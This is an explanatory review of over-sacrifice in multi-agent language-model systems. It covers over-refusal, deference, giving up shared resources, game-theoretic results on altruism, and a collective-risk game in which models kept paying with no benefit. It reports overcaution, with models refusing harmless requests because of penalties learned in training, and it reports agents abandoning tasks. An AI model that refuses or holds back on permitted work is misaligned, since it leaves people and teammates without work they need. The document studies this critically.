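# When trained restraint becomes harmful over-sacrifice in multi-agent AI systems

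## What over-sacrifice means and how to recognise it

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had six copies of one language model play a game in which each copy received 40 units and could contribute part of them to a common fund against a disaster. In one version, the risk of disaster was zero, so the players lost whatever they contributed without preventing anything. Copies of four of the five models tested still contributed between 18 and 37 units each, on average.

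Payments like these are over-sacrifice, which is restraint that does a group, including the people it serves, more harm than good when a better option is available. An agent shows restraint when it holds back from an available action or gain by refusing, deferring or giving. Neither term implies a motive. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) looked for signs that models consider one another's welfare, and they warn that a model that shares may simply be pursuing a larger goal.

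An agent is a language model with tools and some freedom to decide what to do next. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* contrasts this with a workflow, in which a programmer fixes the steps in advance. In a multi-agent system, several agents share a task, a resource or a workplace. Some of these systems are teams. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents with a common forum searched 15 software projects for security holes. In other systems, the agents have no common purpose. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes assistants that work for different users, cannot talk to each other, and draw on the same online service, which slows down for everyone if too many of them use it heavily.

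Agents in one system are often copies of one model, and copies behave alike. When Anthropic started 30 copies on a joint programming project, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. A habit that does little harm to a single user can therefore appear in every agent at once.

Much of an agent's behaviour comes from post-training, the training that follows once a model has learned to predict text. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the model on sample answers. Then human raters or another model score new answers, and the developers train the model to give answers that score well. Some developers also write principles and train the model to follow them.

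### Refusing, deferring and giving

Refusal is the most familiar form of restraint. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents refuse when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is sound, and the other is nearly identical but contains a single flaw, such as a missing detail or a contradictory record, that should make the agent stop and object. An agent that refuses everything handles half of the tasks correctly but never both tasks in a pair. The best of 17 models handled both correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Separate test sets measure over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request.

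Penalties for harmful compliance can produce over-refusal. Suppose training deducts 20 points for a harmful answer and 1 point for a needless refusal. If *p* is the chance that a request is harmful, complying loses 20*p* points on average and refusing loses 1 − *p*. A model that has learned these penalties does best by refusing whenever *p* exceeds 1/21, or about 5%, so it turns down even requests that are 90% likely to be harmless. That may be acceptable for one assistant answering strangers. In a team, a needless refusal does more harm because other agents are waiting for the work, but the model still applies the threshold it learned in training.

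Deferring means leaving a decision to another agent or to a person. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) tested a model in a story about a crew of eight that is short of air, where two must leave so that six can live. In two of 30 runs with the final version of the model, the crew drew lots, most of the agents drawn stayed put, and the air ran out with six or seven still aboard. One of them had written that it was "Happy to go if the group thinks I should". Deference only partly explains this, since the same agent later refused to leave. But the pattern is easy to trace to ordinary assistant training, in which raters like a model that checks before a serious step and leaves the final decision to the user. While a user then decides, another copy of the model may just hand the question back.

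The remaining form is giving up one's own resources or place. Cassel and colleagues put an agent on a shared computing queue with just enough capacity to finish its jobs before a deadline. A second agent then arrived and could run nothing unless the first paused or cancelled some of its jobs. Of five models, Grok 4.3 was the most willing to give up its places. Higher ratings for considerate answers could encourage this, as could written principles promoting kindness or fairness, particularly if the training examples seldom include the person who loses out (here, whoever needed the first agent's results on time). This explanation, like those for refusal and deference above, is plausible but has not been measured.

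Whether ceding the place was a mistake depends on what each job was worth. The jobs in the experiment had no assigned value, so the number of ceded jobs is not enough to tell.

### Two games that put a number on the cost

Researchers often use games from economics because every outcome gives each player a numerical payoff, and group welfare is the sum of those payoffs. Most of these games are social dilemmas, in which the group ends up worse off when each member does what is best for itself.

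In a public goods game, each player either keeps some money or gives it to a fund that grows and pays out equally to everybody. For example, four players might have one unit each and a fund that doubles what they give. If all four give, the fund grows to 8 and each player receives 2. If one keeps its unit, the fund grows to 6, and the three givers end with 1.5 each while the fourth player ends with 2.5. The fourth player is free-riding, which means benefiting from others' contributions without contributing. If all four keep their units, each ends with 1. Every gift in this game adds to the total, so nobody can give too much. Giving can become excessive if the fund has a threshold, for instance if it pays 2 to every player once two have given and nothing extra for further gifts. The totals below follow from the payoff rules that Willis and colleagues use for the two kinds of fund.

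| Players who give | Group total, fund that doubles | Group total, fund that needs two givers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |

With the threshold, the third and fourth givers each lose a unit and help no one. A lone giver also loses a unit and helps no one, but that is because too few others gave.

Shared-resource games replace the fund with something that regrows, such as fish in a lake. In the version by Willis and colleagues, four players might share a lake of 16 fish, the most it can hold. If each takes 2, the remaining 8 grow back to 16 by the next round, so the group can catch 8 fish a round indefinitely. If each takes 4, the lake is empty for good. The usual worry is greed, but players can also take too little. If each took 1 fish, the remaining 12 would also grow back to 16, so the group would eat half as much without leaving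 any more fish for the next round.

Many experiments run these games in self-play, where every player is a copy of the same model. This suits teams that consist of copies, but it can make a fixed habit look like good judgement. In the disaster game of Huynh and colleagues, nearly every copy of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed exactly its even share at every level of risk. When the risk was high, the group did as well as any group could, so only the low-risk games showed that the contributions did not depend on the risk.

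### The best result as a yardstick

To call a sacrifice excessive one needs to know what the group could have had instead. In the disaster game the fund needs 120 units, or 20 from each of six players. If they pay, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 unless the disaster comes, which is worth 40(1 − *p*) on average when *p* is the risk. The best result per player is the larger of the two:

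max{40(1 − *p*), 20}

Paying and not paying have the same expected value when the risk is 50%. At a risk of 10%, not paying is worth 36 units, so a group that pays gives up 16 units per player, or 44% of the expected payoff. At 90%, not paying is worth only 4, and paying is the best move available. This measure is debatable at low risk, since a cautious group might reasonably prefer a certain 20 to a gamble with a higher average. The opening example avoids that objection because at zero risk there is no gamble.

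A sacrifice is useful when losing one member prevents a greater loss. In the crew short of air, two departures save six lives, but a third ends another life without saving anyone. Zarov and colleagues count such departures separately as unnecessary deaths, which averaged 0.73 per run at an early stage of the model's training.

Over-sacrifice is harder to distinguish from plain error. Copies of Grok 4.20 kept paying into the disaster fund long after it was full, which looks like extreme generosity. But the game did not display the running total, and Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that faulty arithmetic may explain some of the late payments. Repeating the game with the total displayed would help separate the two explanations, because an agent that had only miscounted should stop paying once the fund is full. Copies of Qwen3-235B, by contrast, paid steadily for nine rounds, but nearly all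 paid nothing in the tenth, and the fund almost always fell short. Each had given up about 18 units for no protection, yet at most levels of risk above one half, they would have done better by giving slightly more.

### Four questions for every case

A short calculation gives the group's best outcome in the games above. Nobody knows the best outcome for the computing queue, and much of what agents do in real workplaces is more like the queue than the games. When the best outcome is unknown, a case can show that agents held back, and perhaps that someone lost by it, but not that the group as a whole lost.

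Recognising over-sacrifice requires checking whether restraint caused the shortfall. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, let groups of agents fish a shared lake and recorded how many rounds each group survived. A run ends when the fish run out or when the first agent starves, so a short run can mean that the agents took too much or too little. Comparing the catch with the largest sustainable catch shows which. Sometimes restraint and loss occur together without much connection between them. Anthropic ordered three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. Some of these contests ended because all but one agent gave up. The agents that gave up left their tasks undone, but the contradictory orders had already made it impossible for all three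 to succeed.

It is easiest to assume too much when judging whether restraint came from training, from the prompt or from an obvious even split. In the disaster game, the even split is easy to find because 120 units divided among six players and ten rounds is 2, one of only three payments allowed. The prompt matters too. When it stated that only the player's own cash counted, Claude Haiku 4.5's average payment at zero risk fell to 0.3 units, from 18.0 under otherwise identical wording. Huynh and colleagues mention post-training as another possible cause, but only as a hypothesis. The effects of prompt and training are also hard to separate. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) observes that a model told it is in a "public goods game" has probably encountered such games in its training data.

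The direct way to test whether post-training makes models give more is to compare a model before and after it, and the results do not favour that explanation. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven families of open models in games of 200 rounds. When the agents could see the last forty rounds, the post-trained versions cooperated less, on average, than the base versions in all six games with two options. In the public goods game with the highest return on giving, base models contributed 59.8% of the time and the fully post-trained ones 42.2%. Base models hardly changed their contributions when the return fell, so some of their apparent generosity may be closer to indifference. Still, *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) found evidence in the same direction inside one model, Llama-3-8B. The base version's internal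 leaning towards cooperation in a two-player prisoner's dilemma was already close to its maximum, and instruction tuning reduced it.

These models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger commercial models go through other kinds of post-training. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports cooperation rates across 25 models, ranging from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and attributes the differences to how developers train them. That explanation seems likely, but finished products also differ in size and data, so we can't tell from a gap between two of them which stage produced it, and the cause has to be established case by case.

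Often the only way to tell whether less restraint would have worked better is to rerun the same situation with agents that hold back less. In the fishery simulated by Gupta and colleagues, when fish stocks grew slowly, groups of larger models survived longer if they started from altruistic norms. When stocks grew quickly, smaller models often survived longer from a selfish start, and some altruistic groups took so little that members starved. Removing restraint altogether can also cause harm. In tests by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, one agent cancelled a traveller's flight before discovering that no later flight had a suitable seat.

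## When caring more about others lowers the group's total

Suppose two agents need the same tool, and only one can use it at a time. If only one yields, it gets 1 and the agent using the tool gets 3. If both yield, the tool lies idle and each gets 0. If both grab it, they spoil each other's work and each loses 1. The best total is 4, which the pair reaches whenever exactly one yields, but two agents that always yield get a total of 0.

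That zero may come from a fixed habit of yielding rather than too much concern for the other agent. An agent that wanted the highest total would use the tool if it knew that its partner was about to yield, because that raises the total from 0 to 4, while an agent with a fixed habit would yield anyway. A tester can separate concern from habit by telling the agent that its partner has already stepped back and checking whether it then uses the tool.

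The choice is harder when neither agent knows what the other will do. One could always use the tool while the other always yields, but identical agents can't settle who does which unless something outside the game distinguishes them. Each agent is left to randomise, using the tool with the same probability *p*. In an equilibrium, no agent can do better, by its own standard, by changing only its own behaviour. Agents that randomise in equilibrium must therefore find using and yielding equally good, since otherwise they would pick the better one.

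Selfish agents count only their own payoff. An agent that uses the tool gets −1 if its partner also uses it and 3 if not, which averages 3 − 4*p*, where *p* is the probability that the partner uses the tool. An agent that yields gets 1 if its partner uses the tool and 0 otherwise, which averages *p*. The two averages are equal when *p* is 0.6, so each agent expects 0.6 and the pair expects 1.2 in total.

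Agents that maximise the sum compare totals instead. If an agent uses the tool, the total is −2 when the other agent also uses it and 4 when the other yields, which averages 4 − 6*p*. If it yields, the total is 4 when the other uses the tool and 0 when both yield, which averages 4*p*. These averages are equal when *p* is 0.4, and the pair then gets 1.6 on average. No other shared probability does better, because exactly one agent uses the tool with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) and both do with probability *p*², so the expected total is 8*p* − 10*p*², which peaks at 0.4. Concern therefore raises the group's total here by making the agents yield more often.

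Caring even more about the partner lowers the total again. Suppose two agents care only about each other's payoff. Using the tool gives the partner −1 if the partner also uses it and 1 if the partner yields, which averages 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the probability that the partner uses the tool. Yielding gives the partner 3 or 0 in the same two cases, which averages 3*p*. The two averages are equal at *p* = 0.2. When both agents use the tool with that probability, their total is back at 1.2, the same as for selfish agents. If they yield more often than that, their total falls below the selfish pair's.

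Agents that take turns in an agreed order do better than all of these, getting a total of 4 every round, or 2 each on average. Even selfish agents would keep to the order, because the one whose turn it is would drop from 3 to 0 by yielding, and the other would drop from 1 to −1 by grabbing the tool.

### How concern can trap a group

Agents that do respond to each other, and weigh everyone's costs correctly, can still end up worse off than selfish ones. Much of the theory concerns congestion games, in which agents choose among shared resources, such as roads or servers, that slow down as more agents use them. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, suppose that each agent minimises

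(1 − α) × its own delay + α × the total delay

An agent with α = 0 is selfish, and one with α = 1 cares only about the total, in which its own delay counts like any other. The price of anarchy is the total delay in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total, in whichever game of a given class makes this ratio largest. Caragiannis and colleagues derived it in 2010 for partly altruistic agents, and in the notation of Chen and colleagues it is

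(5 + 4α) / (2 + α)

The ratio is 2.5 for selfish agents, 2.8 at α = 0.5 and 3 at α = 1. The formula applies to atomic games, where each agent is large enough to slow the others noticeably. It also requires that delays rise linearly with the number of users and that all agents have the same α.

A small network with three agents can reach the ratio of 3. Each agent sends data by a short route or a long one. Each agent using a slow link adds 2 minutes to the delay for everyone on it, so two users wait 4 minutes each. On a fast link, each agent adds 1 minute.

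| Agent | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| A | slow 1, fast 1 | slow 2, slow 3, fast 2 |
| B | slow 2, fast 2 | slow 1, slow 3, fast 3 |
| C | slow 3, fast 3 | slow 1, slow 2, fast 1 |

If everyone takes the short route, nobody shares a link, and each agent needs 3 minutes, for a total of 9. If everyone takes the long route, every slow link has two users, and each agent needs 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 minutes, for a total of 27. Suppose the group has landed there and A considers switching to its short route:

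| Delay in minutes | All on long routes | Only A switches | All on short routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| C | 9 | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 27 | 9 |

A selfish agent switches to the short route because it saves a minute. The short route is quicker for each agent whatever the others do, so three selfish agents always end up with the best total. An agent that cares only about the total has no reason to switch, because C loses the minute that A saves. All three such agents can therefore stay where they are.

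Agents can get stuck even without an exact tie. If slow links took 1.9 minutes per user, A's switch would raise the total from 25.8 to 25.9, so agents minimising the total would prefer to stay, even though the best total is 8.7, about a third as much. In the original network, if A had switched anyway, B could have followed and cut the total to 21, and C could then have cut it to 9. But each agent judges its own move with the others' choices held fixed, so it misses a step that lowers the total only once others follow.

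Chen and colleagues write that an altruistic player "accepts more states of the game as 'stable'", because the harm that moving would do to others gives it extra reasons not to move. This makes good states stable as well as bad ones. In the best equilibrium, the total is at most 2/(1 + α) times the lowest possible, where α is the level of concern for others. This bound falls from 2 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1. Fully concerned agents would therefore stay in the best arrangement if they reached it, but they may not reach it.

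*When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006) makes a similar point with a simple game in which altruism creates coordination problems that selfish agents do not have. It adds that agents who care somewhat about others, but more about themselves, can do worse than selfish ones even without a coordination problem.

Shared bills can produce a similar trap. In an example based on a construction in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011), four agents split the cost of a service priced at 8, although one priced at 1 would serve them just as well. Each pays 2, so a selfish agent would switch to the cheaper service and pay 1. The group would then pay 9 for the two services until the others switched too. For an agent with α = 0.5, the 1 it would save and the 1 added to the group's bill cancel out, so it has no reason to switch. As α approaches 1, the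 possible waste grows without limit.

Concern does help in load balancing, where each agent puts one job on one machine and every machine is open to everyone. Suppose each job on machine 1 takes as many minutes as there are jobs on that machine, while a job on machine 2 always takes 2 minutes. Two selfish agents may both settle on machine 1, where each waits 2 minutes, since neither gains by moving. An agent that cares about the total moves to machine 2. Its own delay stays at 2, the other's falls to 1, and the total drops from 4 to 3, the lowest possible. With linear delays, the worst ratio between the total agents settle on and the lowest possible total in games of this kind is 4/(3 + α), where α is the level of concern. The ratio falls from 4/3 for selfish agents (α = 0) to 1 for fully concerned ones (α = 1). In these games, whenever a better arrangement exists, some single move lowers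 the total, so no agent has to make a move that helps only after later moves.

This assumes that each agent settles on one machine. Suppose instead that ten agents choose at random among ten identical machines that take 1 minute per job. The expected total is 19 minutes, compared with 10 if each machine gets one job. Choosing at random is an equilibrium no matter how much the agents care about one another. They lack an agreed order, as they did with the tool.

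The size of the agents matters too. When each one is a negligible part of the traffic and all are equally concerned for others, greater concern lowers the worst ratio for linear delays from 4/3 to 1. The effect is less predictable when agents differ in how much they care about others. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, note that in some networks a population with some altruists can have worse congestion than an entirely selfish one, and they look for conditions under which altruists are sure to help.

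### Help that others count on

A selfish agent may also exploit one that cares about others. Suppose the selfish agent needs a report that is worth 10 points to it. Writing the report takes effort equivalent to 2 points for the agent or 5 points for a colleague. The group's total is 8 if the agent writes it, 5 if the colleague does and 0 if nobody does. A colleague that maximises the group's total will write the report if the agent doesn't. An agent that expects this leaves the report to the colleague, which saves the agent 2 points but lowers the total from 8 to 5. If the colleague could commit to not helping, the agent would write the report.

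The economist James Buchanan analysed this problem in his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (reprinted in 2025). According to *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, he assumed nothing about why the Samaritan helps, and altruism alone does not explain the dilemma. The colleague's motive makes no difference in the example either. A colleague that helps out of habit invites the same dependence, because the agent only has to expect help.

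Whether the helper can avoid the loss depends partly on who acts first. In *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid*, Dijkstra (2006) finds that an altruist who moves first can reach her best outcome exactly when a selfish agent's action, at the margin, affects only that agent's own payoff. Writing the report meets this condition, so the helper could reach its best outcome by refusing in advance to help. But it would have to keep refusing even if the report were still missing and help were still worth giving.

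*Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma. A Constitutional Perspective* disputes that this is a dilemma, because the outcome in its model is Pareto-efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing. The outcome for the report is also Pareto-efficient, since the selfish agent would be 2 worse off if it did its own work. But the colleague would be 5 better off, so the present arrangement still leaves the group 3 worse off.

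The group can lose even when the recipient of help also cares about others. *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (Alger and Weibull, 2017) describes a model by Lindbeck and Weibull in which people who care about one another save too little for old age because they expect help. Everyone would be better off if they could all commit to not helping.

### Threats that concern makes hollow

Concern for others can also weaken the punishments that sustain cooperation. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argue that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they "may be extremely reluctant to punish betrayals". Alger and Weibull work through the argument for two players who meet repeatedly. Each gets 6 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 0. Selfish players can sustain cooperation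 by threatening to defect forever after any defection, if each round counts at least half as much to them as the one before.

Now suppose each player adds half of its partner's payoff to its own. Against a cooperator, defecting is worth 10 and cooperating is worth 6 + 3 = 9, so defecting is still tempting. Against a defector, defecting is worth 2 + 1 = 3 and cooperating is worth 0 + 5 = 5, so the player would rather put up with a betrayal than punish it. Its partner can foresee this, so the threat of punishment doesn't deter the partner from defecting.

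The threat fails in this way whenever the weight on the partner's payoff is between 1/4 and 2/3, because players are then unwilling to punish defection but still tempted to defect. Below 1/4, they are willing to punish, and concern for the partner makes cooperation easier by reducing the temptation to defect. Above 2/3, they cooperate without any threat.

But that gap depends on the form of punishment, and Alger and Weibull consider only permanent mutual defection. With a weight of one half, players could deter betrayal by threatening a different punishment, in which the culprit has to cooperate while the victim defects. Each round is then worth 5 to the culprit instead of 9. Both players would carry out this punishment, because the culprit would get only 3 by defecting as well, and the victim gets 10 by defecting but 9 by cooperating. Moderately concerned players can therefore still enforce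 an agreement, but they need to have settled on a punishment that they would be willing to carry out.

In larger groups, members may punish free-riders out of resentment. Hwang and Bowles (2012), in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, model a public goods game in which members punish anyone who contributes less than the fraction (*r* − *a*)/2*r* of a full contribution, where *a* is the members' altruism and *r* is the strength of their wish to repay good or bad conduct. If *r* is 0.8, this threshold falls from 50% to 25% as *a* rises from 0 to 0.4. Over a middle range of altruism, members give just enough to avoid punishment, so their contributions fall as altruism rises. Beyond that range, they give more because they value what others receive.

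Hwang and Bowles cite some evidence for the link in people. In an experiment with American students, those who were one standard deviation more altruistic spent 0.13 standard deviations less on punishing low contributors. The effect is small, and a comparison between individuals cannot show what would happen if a whole group became more altruistic.

### What this theory assumes about agents

The price of anarchy describes a worst case. A rise from 2.5 to 3 means that agents in some network could get stuck in an outcome that bad, but we can infer little from it about an ordinary network. In 2014, Chen and colleagues knew of no systematic real-world study of the effect, and they did not expect their simple weighting of own and total cost to describe real behaviour accurately.

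The calculations also assume that agents know the payoffs, keep the same degree of concern throughout and choose the best action given what the others do. Language models may do none of this. In the disaster game of Huynh and colleagues, changing the prompt ended nearly all of Claude Haiku 4.5's payments at zero risk. No single value of α describes its behaviour under both prompts, and we cannot use a theorem about agents with a given α to predict how the model will behave under each prompt.

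Concern for the other players' payoffs cannot explain why copies of a model pay in the zero-risk game, because a payment there benefits no other player. An agent that maximised the group's total would pay nothing, and so would one that cared partly about itself and partly about the others. Copies that pay anyway may be following a habit, misreading the rules or pursuing something that the payoffs leave out.

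## Paying to prevent a disaster that is not coming: the collective-risk game

Researchers call the disaster game a collective-risk dilemma. They first ran it with people, as a small model of the effort to prevent dangerous climate change. Each of the six players starts with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, every player privately pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool, and then everyone sees what each player paid. Nobody gets a payment back. If the pool holds at least 120 units at the end, the players keep whatever they have left. If it holds less, a single lottery for the whole group determines whether they all lose what they have left, with probability *p*, or all keep it.

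### When paying is worth it

The group starts with 240 units. If it pays a total of *X* and reaches the target, it keeps 240 − *X*, which is largest when *X* is exactly 120. If it falls short, it keeps (1 − *p*)(240 − *X*) on average, which is largest when *X* is zero. The best plan is therefore to pay exactly 120 or nothing at all, and paying nothing is better when

240(1 − *p*) > 120

That holds whenever *p* is below one half. At a risk of 10%, the group keeps an average of 216 units if nobody pays and 120 if it fills the pool, which works out to the 36 and 20 units per player in the earlier example.

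The comparison changes during the game because players can't recover what they have already paid. Suppose all six players have paid 2 in each of the first nine rounds, so the pool stands at 108. If they each pay 2 again, everyone keeps 20 for certain. Stopping would leave each player with 22(1 − *p*) on average, which is less than 20 whenever *p* exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. At a risk of 10%, a group should never start paying, but a group that has already paid for nine rounds should finish.

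Selfish players would also get the low-risk game right. A player that pays nothing keeps at least 40(1 − *p*) on average, so no selfish player will pay more than 40*p* towards a pool of exactly 120. Six such payments can add up to 120 only if *p* is at least one half. Below one half, the only equilibrium is that nobody pays, which is also best for the group. Above one half there is a real dilemma, because sharing out exactly 120 is an equilibrium if nobody pays more than 40*p*, but so is everyone paying nothing, since no player can fill the pool alone.

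Paying helps nobody when the risk of disaster is zero, when the pool is already full, or when it can no longer be filled before the game ends. A player that pays in these cases only loses money, regardless of its attitude toward risk or the other players.

### How five models played

Huynh and colleagues tested one model from each of five developers, choosing models that a company might plausibly run in large numbers. The models made 187,000 decisions in 3,950 games. In 550 of these games, six copies of one model played each other at eleven levels of risk from 0% to 100%. The table covers those 550 games and shows the loss relative to the best average payoff available at each level of risk.

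| Model | Units paid per copy at zero risk | Games reaching the target | Share of best payoff lost | Largest source of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% | Paying at low risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 21% | Paying at low risk |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 25% | Paying at low risk |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 57% | Stopping in the last round |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 80% | Paying past the target |

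Every model except Grok 4.20 paid about 20 units per copy at every positive level of risk. GPT-5.6 Luna's payments depended on whether there was any risk, but not on how large it was.

People respond to the risk more than the models did. In the original experiment, human groups reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* notes that most groups missed the target by a small margin, so they contributed nearly enough and still risked losing the rest of their money. They also had a reason outside the game to contribute, which the models lacked. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a full pool bought a newspaper advertisement about climate change. Even with this added reason, no group filled the pool when the risk was low.

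Payments made when the risk was below one half account for half of the models' combined loss. The clearest example is Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which paid an even share at every risk. It lost almost nothing when the risk was one half or more, but between 17% and 50% of the best possible result at lower risks.

Another 30% of the loss comes from payments made after the pool was already full. Grok 4.20's groups filled the pool in about the seventh round, and each copy then paid another 13 units on average. When a shortfall meant certain disaster, its copies paid 39.9 of their 40 units, which left almost nothing to protect. The success rate does not show this overpayment. Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite both reached the target in every game, but Grok's copies kept 5 units on average and Gemini's kept 20.

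The remaining fifth comes from groups that missed the target when the risk was one half or more. Most were groups of Qwen3-235B, whose copies nearly all stopped paying in the tenth round. Every Qwen group would have succeeded if each copy had repeated its previous move. At 90% risk, these groups kept about 2 units per copy, half of what they would have kept by never paying. The skipping seems to depend on the round number, because copies skipped the last payment just as often when the group needed it as when it did not.

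GPT-5.6 Luna also missed the target in 23 of 100 games with a positive risk, for a reason similar to the one in the case of the two agents and their shared tool. When the other five players could reach the target by paying 2 each, its copies skipped the last payment about half the time, and often too many skipped at once. Its groups reached the target in 92% of the games in which they entered the last round exactly on schedule, when every payment was needed, but in only 27% of those in which they entered it slightly ahead.

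### What the prompt changes

The standard prompt describes payments into a "climate account" with a total that the group "must" reach, and it mentions the even split twice. The prompt gives the player no goal of its own. Huynh and colleagues changed each of these features separately. Deleting the two mentions of the even split did not reduce payments. Copies of Qwen3-235B raised their payments from about 18 units to 35, and copies of Grok 4.20 raised theirs to the full 40, so the mentions had been holding payments down for these two models.

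Players also kept making most of the zero-risk payments when neutral words replaced the loaded ones. Keeping the neutral words and adding that only the player's own final cash mattered had a much larger effect.

| Units paid per copy | Neutral words, zero risk | Own cash as goal, zero risk | Own cash as goal, 10% risk | Own cash as goal, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
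| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Given a goal, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost stopped paying when there was no risk of disaster, but they still paid a full share at a 10% risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and a full share at high risk. The 7.7 units it paid at 10% risk never filled the pool, so they did nothing to prevent the disaster.

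The experiment lacks an important control in which the models' goal is to maximize the group's total. A player with that goal should also pay nothing at zero risk, so it is unclear whether payments stopped because the models had a clear objective or because that objective was selfish.

### Right answers, unchanged play

In 150 of the games, Huynh and colleagues also questioned one player in separate calls, so that its answers could not affect its play. All the models answered every question about the rules correctly. A harder question was whether a player would end up with more cash on average by paying 2 in every round and reaching the target, or by paying nothing all game and missing it.

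Claude Haiku 4.5 always answered correctly, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did so 99% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Luna 84%. At 10% risk, these three models almost always answered that paying nothing was better, but they still paid 20.1 units on average. At 90% risk, they mostly answered that paying was better, and they paid 20.3. Qwen3-235B answered that paying nothing was better at every risk, including 90%, but still paid 18 units.

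These answers don't prove that a model knew its best move, because the question is about what happens to the whole group, and a player controls only its own payments. A player that dislikes risk could also answer correctly and still choose to pay.

But other experiments find a similar gap between judgement and action. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) calls it the knowing-doing gap. To measure it, the researchers had a model calculate a score for each available action, then checked separately whether the scores were right and whether the model picked the best action. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), researchers extracted three models' internal beliefs about hidden features of a game, such as the opponent's strategy. The best response to those beliefs would have earned more than the models' own play in about 95% of games. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026)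 gives three examples from a simple grid world in which a model correctly reports that a wall blocks its way and then walks into it.

Having an agent compare the plans before each move might help. Huynh and colleagues did not test this, and they point out that reasoning models can free-ride more in public goods games.

### Partners that make paying pointless

In another 1,000 games, a single model played with five scripted partners. In 500 of these games, the partners either never paid, which left the model unable to fill the pool, or always paid 4, which filled the pool without it. The model's best response in both cases was to pay nothing, but no model did so in any of these 500 games. In the other 500, the partners paid an even share. The models played optimally in 186 of the 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best total for the model to pay happened to be 20.

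Early payments are reasonable, since the model doesn't know that its partners follow a script. But by the end of the sixth round, the outcome is nearly always settled. If the five partners have each paid 4 per round, they have put in 120 by then. If they have paid nothing, all six players together can add at most 96 in the last four rounds, which is almost always too little.

At that point, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost stopped paying, and GPT-5.6 Luna stopped entirely. Qwen3-235B paid another 12 units when its partners never paid and another 8 when they always paid 4. Grok 4.20 paid another 11 and 16 units in the same two cases.

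Most of these models adapt their payments to their partners but hardly to the level of risk. In games with partners that always paid the same amount, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in payments for the four models other than Grok 4.20. The level of risk, alone or in combination with the type of partner, explained at most 5%, whereas it would have explained half for a player that always chose the best response.

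### Why they might pay

A strong dislike of risk could justify paying 20 units at 10% risk. Economists often describe this dislike with a number γ, where a player values final cash *w* at *w*^(1−γ)/(1 − γ) for γ below 1. A player with γ = 0 cares only about the average, and a higher γ gives more weight to the chance of ending with nothing. Such a player prefers a certain 20 to a gamble on 40 when

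γ ≥ 1 − log₂(1/(1 − *p*))

At 10% risk, the player would pay only if γ is at least 0.85. If γ is 1 or more, the player would pay to avoid any risk of losing everything. *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) found that training models to be ethical made them more cautious investors, and that explicit instructions about risk did not easily undo this. Caution is therefore a plausible reason for some payments at low risk.

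Caution cannot explain payments made at zero risk or after the outcome is settled. GPT-5.6 Luna made neither kind of payment, so caution explains its behavior better, but still not well. A very cautious player would be unlikely to skip its last payment in the hope that others make theirs. Even when a shortfall meant certain disaster, Luna's groups missed the target in four games out of ten.

The even split explains how much the models pay better than it explains why they pay at all. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still paid almost exactly 2 per round when the prompt no longer mentioned the split. But when the prompt stated a goal, Gemini's copies paid almost nothing at zero risk, even though that prompt mentioned the split twice. The even split also doesn't explain why copies of Grok 4.20 paid nearly twice as much.

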